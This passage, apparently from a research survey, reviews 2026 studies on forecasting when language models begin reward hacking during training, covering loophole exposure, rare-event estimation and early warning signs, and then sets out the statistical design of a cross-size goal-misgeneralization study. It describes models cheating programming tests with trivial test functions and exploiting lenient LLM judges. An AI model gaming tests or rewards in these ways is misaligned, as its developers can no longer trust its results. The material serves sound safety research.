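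The starting rate predicts onset less well when other training conditions vary too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the loophole was that a model could write its own test function and make it trivial to pass. In the rest, it could memorise the examples in the question. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts (sampled attempts) are hacks. A model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach onset, and the same starting model could have very different onsets depending on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate.

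They built a simulator that combines starting rates with a rule for how rates change. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated rollouts, then updates the probabilities roughly as follows:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and the β term can introduce new ones. Both depend on the whole batch of rollouts, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

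Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to forecast onset in eight training setups for the larger one. They compared the median onset in 100 simulations of each setup with the median in real runs. The average error was 11.3 percent, and the rank correlation between forecast and real onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setup to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67.

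One of the eight setups, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. This may be because runs that never reached the onset were assigned the last training step as their onset. Without this setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent, still less than half that of the real runs.

Of these forecasts, SimHack comes closest to extrapolating across model sizes, but it needed the larger model's own starting rates, which the researchers measured with up to 1,024 rollouts per problem. It also forecasts when a known loophole will take over on a familiar set of problems. A developer could use it to plan a large model's training, but not to predict that model's starting tendencies from small models.

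A starting rate also says nothing about how often the reward favours the behaviour. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a measure they call *exposure*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". With 256 answers per training step, the exposure of each worthless pattern is

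exposure = 256 × (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

A pattern that the model produces 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 30 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A pattern produced 1 percent of the time and accepted 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second three times as often.

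Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps to onset, as the simple margin equation suggests. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, the model again exploited the pattern with higher exposure first. Onset fell within the predicted window each time, but always before its midpoint.

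The low starting rates in this study were partly artificial. The original model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers and exploited none of them within 300 steps, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them more often.

A low probability also gave warning only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and scales the result by their spread. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted one gets a boost of

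√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts two-thirds. On easy problems, a worthless answer earns little more than its competitors, and even patterns with high exposure never spread. Exposure also did not predict later outcomes. In four runs, the more common but less often accepted pattern led at first, but in three of them the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

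### Rates too low to count

When a behaviour is too rare to count directly, researchers can estimate its rate with *importance sampling*. They draw samples from a second model that shows the behaviour more often, then reduce each sample's weight to reflect how unlikely the original model was to produce it.

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI used this method to look for early signs of reward hacking in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a copy, the donor, to exploit flaws in programming tests. They took the opening words of the donor's reasoning, had the original model continue from there, and checked whether it produced an exploit. For m attempts at a problem, the estimate is

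estimated rate = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the opening used in attempt i, p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ) are its probabilities under the original model and the donor, and Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. If the donor writes a certain opening 10 percent of the time and the original model writes it 0.001 percent of the time, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

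The researchers trained the original model on other kinds of exploit. At several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), they compared the estimates with the real rate, which they measured by brute force.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
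| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the real rate rose. The last estimate in the table is not a valid probability. The method became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

The estimator is unbiased in theory, but only because a very rare sample with an enormous weight would occasionally offset all the low estimates. In practice, the donor's openings contained deliberate reasoning about cheating, so they missed the most common route to an exploit. Most early exploits looked accidental, and at checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A model may also react differently to reasoning that it did not write.

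The trend in the estimates was more useful for forecasting than their level. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the rate would pass 10 percent later in training. All six types that passed 10 percent had higher slopes than any of the ten cases that did not. However, eight of those ten cases came from training without exploits, so the test mostly separated models that were learning to exploit from models that weren't. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

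The same comparison included a simpler graded measure, the log-probability of example exploits placed straight after the question, which predicted no better than chance. This counts against using the likelihood of a fixed answer as an early warning, at least for a model that normally reasons before answering.

Importance sampling can work well in simpler settings. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a copy of the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. It tests this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, the estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95 percent of repeated runs, using 128 samples each after training the copy. But these events had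 precise definitions, such as the presence of particular tokens. "Pursues the wrong goal" is much harder to define, and if the definition covers only one form of the behaviour, the estimate will miss the others.

### Signs that appear before the behaviour

Other early signs come from what a model can work out about its reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model with tests that it could cheat. At regular intervals, they showed it the same set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong program could pass. Judge models rated the answers from 0 to 5.

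The average ratings, rescaled to 0–1, passed 0.25 at steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as a rate of at least 25 percent at two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164. They also combined the three ratings into a single score, the share of cheating programs for which the model scored at least 4 on every question. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, this score was associated with a difference in later hacking that the current rate alone would not have revealed. Twenty steps later, the hacking rate was 5 percent for checkpoints with a low score and 37 percent for those with a high score.

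Lead times like these depend on the cut-offs. Lyu and colleagues count a sustained rise of 5 percentage points as the onset, while Beigi and colleagues use 25 percent and Deng and colleagues use 50 percent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a range of possible onset steps for each run because exploitation emerged gradually.

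Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward to sound tests partway through training. The hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. After they brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Judged by the hacking rate alone, the problem would have seemed to be gone. But if the reward had stayed sound, the high score would have been a false alarm. The score measures whether a model knows how to cheat, which is closer to a capability than a preference.

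### From reward hacking to misgeneralized goals

When the warnings succeeded, researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had measured it in situations like those that came later. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the reward also favoured the behaviour, so training could strengthen a small tendency towards it.

That last condition often fails for goal misgeneralization. In ordinary training situations, reinforcement favours neither goal, so Δ is zero. In situations that distinguish the two goals, a sound reward favours the intended one, so Δ is negative for the proxy. A small preference for the proxy may therefore stay small or shrink, whereas a small tendency to hack a flawed reward is likely to grow.

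An exception arises when a model is not yet good at the intended task. In the training by Mishra and colleagues, where option A was always correct, a model that can solve 60 percent of the problems gets an average reward of 0.6 by working them out and 1 by choosing A, so the proxy has an advantage of 0.4. For a model that can solve 98 percent, the advantage is only 0.02, and reinforcement towards the proxy would be about 20 times weaker if both models initially chose A equally often. This could explain why the larger Qwen models rarely used the shortcut, but not why the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used it. Before training, the Llama model chose A about as often as it would have by guessing, so its starting rate did not predict that it would learn the shortcut.

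Forecasting a misgeneralized goal may therefore depend more on knowing the agent's training than on knowing the starting rate. Brown and Young ask how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. They draw on psychological models of how animals learn associations, and propose that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, can explain an agent's goals. They trained agents to seek either one object or two different objects in turn. This tests goal generalization directly, with a sound reward, and varies the training history rather than the size of the network.

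## How to design a comparison across model sizes

To tell a real jump from a scoring effect, a team has to score the same trained models with both pass-fail and graded measures, then check whether the graded preference jumps at the same model size as the pass-fail count. Using fine-tuned language models makes this practical.

Suppose the team takes one family of open models at six sizes (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and fine-tunes each on the same arithmetic questions. Every question has four lettered options and a note saying which one a colleague called Sam would pick. Sam is always right in training, so copying Sam (the proxy) scores as well as working out the answer (the intended goal). The main test uses only questions where Sam's pick is wrong, so every question is a distinguishing situation. The team shuffles the options so that a model can't match Sam's picks by favouring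 one letter.

The arithmetic should be easy enough for the smallest model to solve. Otherwise the smaller models will gain more from copying Sam than the larger ones will, and the models will differ in incentive as well as size.

The study also needs two kinds of control. The first is a set of models trained on the same questions but with Sam's picks made at random, which shows how much models of each size follow Sam even when training gives them no reason to. The second is a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour because it was trained to copy Sam even when Sam is wrong. If the test detects the copying in this model only 40 percent of the time, a low count for another model is weak evidence that it lacks the behaviour. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the behaviour in them.

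### Measuring competence, preference and outcome

The team first tests competence on new questions where Sam is right. A model that does badly on these has a capability failure. But a model that only copies Sam would do well, so the team also needs questions with no note to check whether the model can still do the sums. The team could require a score of 95 percent on both tests and separately report any model that falls short.

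On the main test, the model first answers with a single letter, and the team records the probability of each of the four letters, which gives the log-odds margin between Sam's letter and the correct one. The model then answers the same questions while writing out its working. The team samples ten answers to each question and records whether the final choice is Sam's, the correct one or neither. The second format matters because the letter probabilities may not match what the model does when it writes out its working.

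Sampling the single-letter answers would only add noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n questions, each answered K times, into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

If the probability of a given answer is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Drawing four samples per question instead of one halves the total variance. Using the recorded probability instead of samples removes the within-question variance and cuts the total by two-thirds.

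Lowering the temperature can also remove the variance from sampling answers, but Miller advises against it. At temperature zero every probability becomes 0 or 1, so if the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions triples to 1/4. The average can also change. If the probabilities were spread evenly from one-third to 1, it rises from 67 to 75 percent. This study should therefore include greedy choice (temperature zero) as one of the pass-fail rules it tests, not to reduce noise.

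### Questions and training runs as the units of analysis

When a model answers each of 1,000 questions ten times, its answers to the same question are correlated. With the variances above, the correct standard error is 1.0 percentage points, but treating all 10,000 answers as independent gives 0.5.

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

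Questions built from the same template also need to be grouped when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that grouping them by passage tripled the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of individual items.

Every model should answer the same questions, so that the team can compare two models question by question. The number of questions needed to detect a difference δ in average score 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

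n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference) / δ²

If two models' probabilities are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 727 questions. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, and so gets 969. A test of 1,000 unrelated questions is enough in either case.

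Adding test questions cannot make up for too few training runs. If the scores of runs at the same size have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however long the test is. Runs can also split into two clusters, and a small sample may miss one of them. If a fifth of the runs at some size learn to copy Sam, five runs have a 67 percent chance of including at least one that does, while 14 runs have a 96 percent chance. Fifteen runs per size is therefore a reasonable minimum, or 90 in all before the controls.

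The team should plot every run as a separate dot, without joining dots across sizes. Zhao and colleagues note that reusing a seed number at another size produces an unrelated starting point, so a line joining "seed 3" at two sizes means nothing. To check for clusters, they used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. They had 80 runs per setting, and with 15 runs the test will detect only the clearest splits. Fine-tuning runs share their pre-training, so they probably understate how much separately trained models would differ.

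### How many episodes a rare behaviour needs

If a model copies Sam once in a thousand episodes, the team needs about 3,000 independent episodes (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995) for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Kaur applies the same calculation to safety tests.

The 3,000 episodes should each use a different question. Suppose one question in a thousand always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do. A set of 1,000 questions asked three times each has only a 63 percent chance of containing such a question.

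Detecting the behaviour also takes far fewer episodes than measuring its rate. A team that sees three cases in 3,000 episodes can say only that the rate is probably between 0.02 and 0.29 percent. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the rate takes about 16 cases, or about 16,000 episodes at the observed rate.

Token probabilities may reduce that cost. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that fine-tuning had made rare. Their method compares the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction until failures become common. At an amplification of α*, the team measures the failure rate P* and the slope s, which says how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with amplification. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the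 failures themselves, so one batch is enough. The estimated rate at a lower amplification β is

P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*)s)

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at an amplification (β) of 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the failure rate in the original model, where β is 0, would be about 0.014 percent.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. With around 1,000 labelled answers, the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. Measuring such low rates by direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. In the Sam study, the exaggeration could run from the random-Sam control towards the trained model and beyond. Nobody seems to have tested the method on misgeneralized goals, though. The straight-line extrapolation could fail differently at different sizes, so the team should check it against a direct count on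 at least the smallest model.

### What splitting a score throws away

Counting the questions on which a model prefers Sam's answer discards the size of each margin. Suppose the margins on n questions are normally distributed around the cut-off with standard deviation σ, and the team wants to detect a small shift δ in their average. The average margin changes by δ and has variance σ²/n. The share of margins above the cut-off changes by about δ/(σ√(2π)) and has variance 1/(4n). The squared change divided by the variance is therefore nδ²/σ² for the average and 2/π (about 64%) of that for the count.

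The count therefore keeps about 64 percent of the information, so 1,000 questions scored this way give as much information as about 637 scored by margin. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006), a note for medical researchers, similarly estimates that splitting a measurement at the median is equivalent to losing about a third of the data.

The loss is much worse when nearly all the margins are on one side of the cut-off, as they will be in models that rarely copy Sam. For a cut-off c standard deviations from the average, the efficiency is

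φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. This is 44 percent at one standard deviation, 13 percent at two and 1.5 percent at three. At three standard deviations, 1,000 pass-fail results tell the team as much about a shift in the average as 15 margins would.

These figures assume a normal distribution. If a few questions have extreme margins, the average becomes noisy and a count can be better. For a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, splitting at the middle is twice as efficient as averaging. The team should therefore check the distribution first and report both the median and mean margins.

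### A smooth curve against a step

The fairest way to test whether the preference jumps is to predict the result for a model left out of the fitting. The team fits a smooth curve and a step to the results from the five smaller models, publishes both predictions for the largest, and only then tests it. The results below are invented and assume that margins vary across questions with a spread of 2 nats. The last three columns show the percentage of questions on which Sam's share of the two answers' combined probability exceeds each cut-off.

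| Parameters | Average margin (nats) | Share above 10% | Share above 50% | Share above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.1 | 17% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 billion | −2.8 | 38% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 3 billion | −2.2 | 50% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 7 billion | −1.1 | 71% | 29% | 4.9% |
| 14 billion | −0.4 | 82% | 42% | 9.7% |
| 32 billion (held out) | 0.4 | 90% | 58% | 18.4% |

A straight line fitted to the first five margins rises by 2.56 nats per tenfold increase in size and predicts 0.53 for the largest model. The best-fitting step function averages −3.03 for the three smallest models and −0.75 for the next two, so it predicts −0.75 for the largest. If the 15 runs of the largest model average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval for their mean is −0.04 to 0.84. The line's prediction falls inside this interval, while the step's falls well outside it. The prediction that nothing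 changes after 14 billion parameters, which is worth including as a simple alternative, also falls well outside.

If a pass-fail count jumped in models like these, the scoring rule would be the likely cause, because the margin stayed on its trend line. A margin of 4 in the largest model would be different, because neither curve would have predicted it. A step fitted to the smaller sizes can't predict a second one. The team would need to train models between 14 and 32 billion parameters to see how abrupt the rise was, since the largest size adds only one point to the curve, however many runs it has.

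The team could instead fit one S-shaped curve with adjustable steepness, like the response curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use. Such a curve approaches a step as its steepness increases. With five model sizes, the fit rarely shows whether the rise is gradual or abrupt. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring sizes, every sufficiently steep curve fits equally well.

When runs form two clusters, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs do. Here that means one forecast for the share of runs that learn to copy Sam and another for the margin within each cluster.

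### When a cut-off is the right measure

Some outcomes are yes or no. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, criticises sorting patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who didn't, but accepts that some dichotomies are natural, such as whether a patient is alive or dead at the end of a lung cancer trial. Whether an agent has deleted the wrong database is a similar case, because the owner's loss is the same however narrow the margin was.

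Release decisions also need a cut-off, which should be based on the costs. If each use of a model is worth $1 and each copied error costs $1,000, release pays only if the error rate is below 0.1 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence of being under that limit needs 2,995 episodes with no errors, or about 4,700 with at most one. The developer has to choose between these plans beforehand, because continuing after seeing one error in 3,000 episodes gives the model a second chance to pass. Under the zero-error plan, even a model with half the permitted error rate would fail 78 percent of the time.

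The required strength of evidence is a separate choice. Kaur derives it from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is 100 times worse, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the results must be at least 100 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If a safe model has an error rate of 0.05 percent and an unsafe one 0.1 percent, reaching that ratio takes 9,204 episodes without an error.

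Before testing any model, the team running the Sam study could register three rules. An episode counts as proxy pursuit if the final answer is Sam's wrong option. Unreadable answers count as neither outcome. The onset is the smallest size at which the median run copies Sam on at least 10 percent of questions. Altman and Royston accept recognised cut-offs, round numbers, or values from earlier studies. They say researchers should never try several cut-offs and keep the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

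A team can report several cut-offs without being selective if it publishes them all. In the table, the share of questions that pass first reaches 10 percent at 0.5 billion parameters or fewer with a cut-off of 10 percent, at 3 billion with a cut-off of 50 percent, and at 32 billion with a cut-off of 90 percent. A paper that reported only the 90 percent cut-off would present copying as a problem of the largest model, although the margin had been rising since the smallest.
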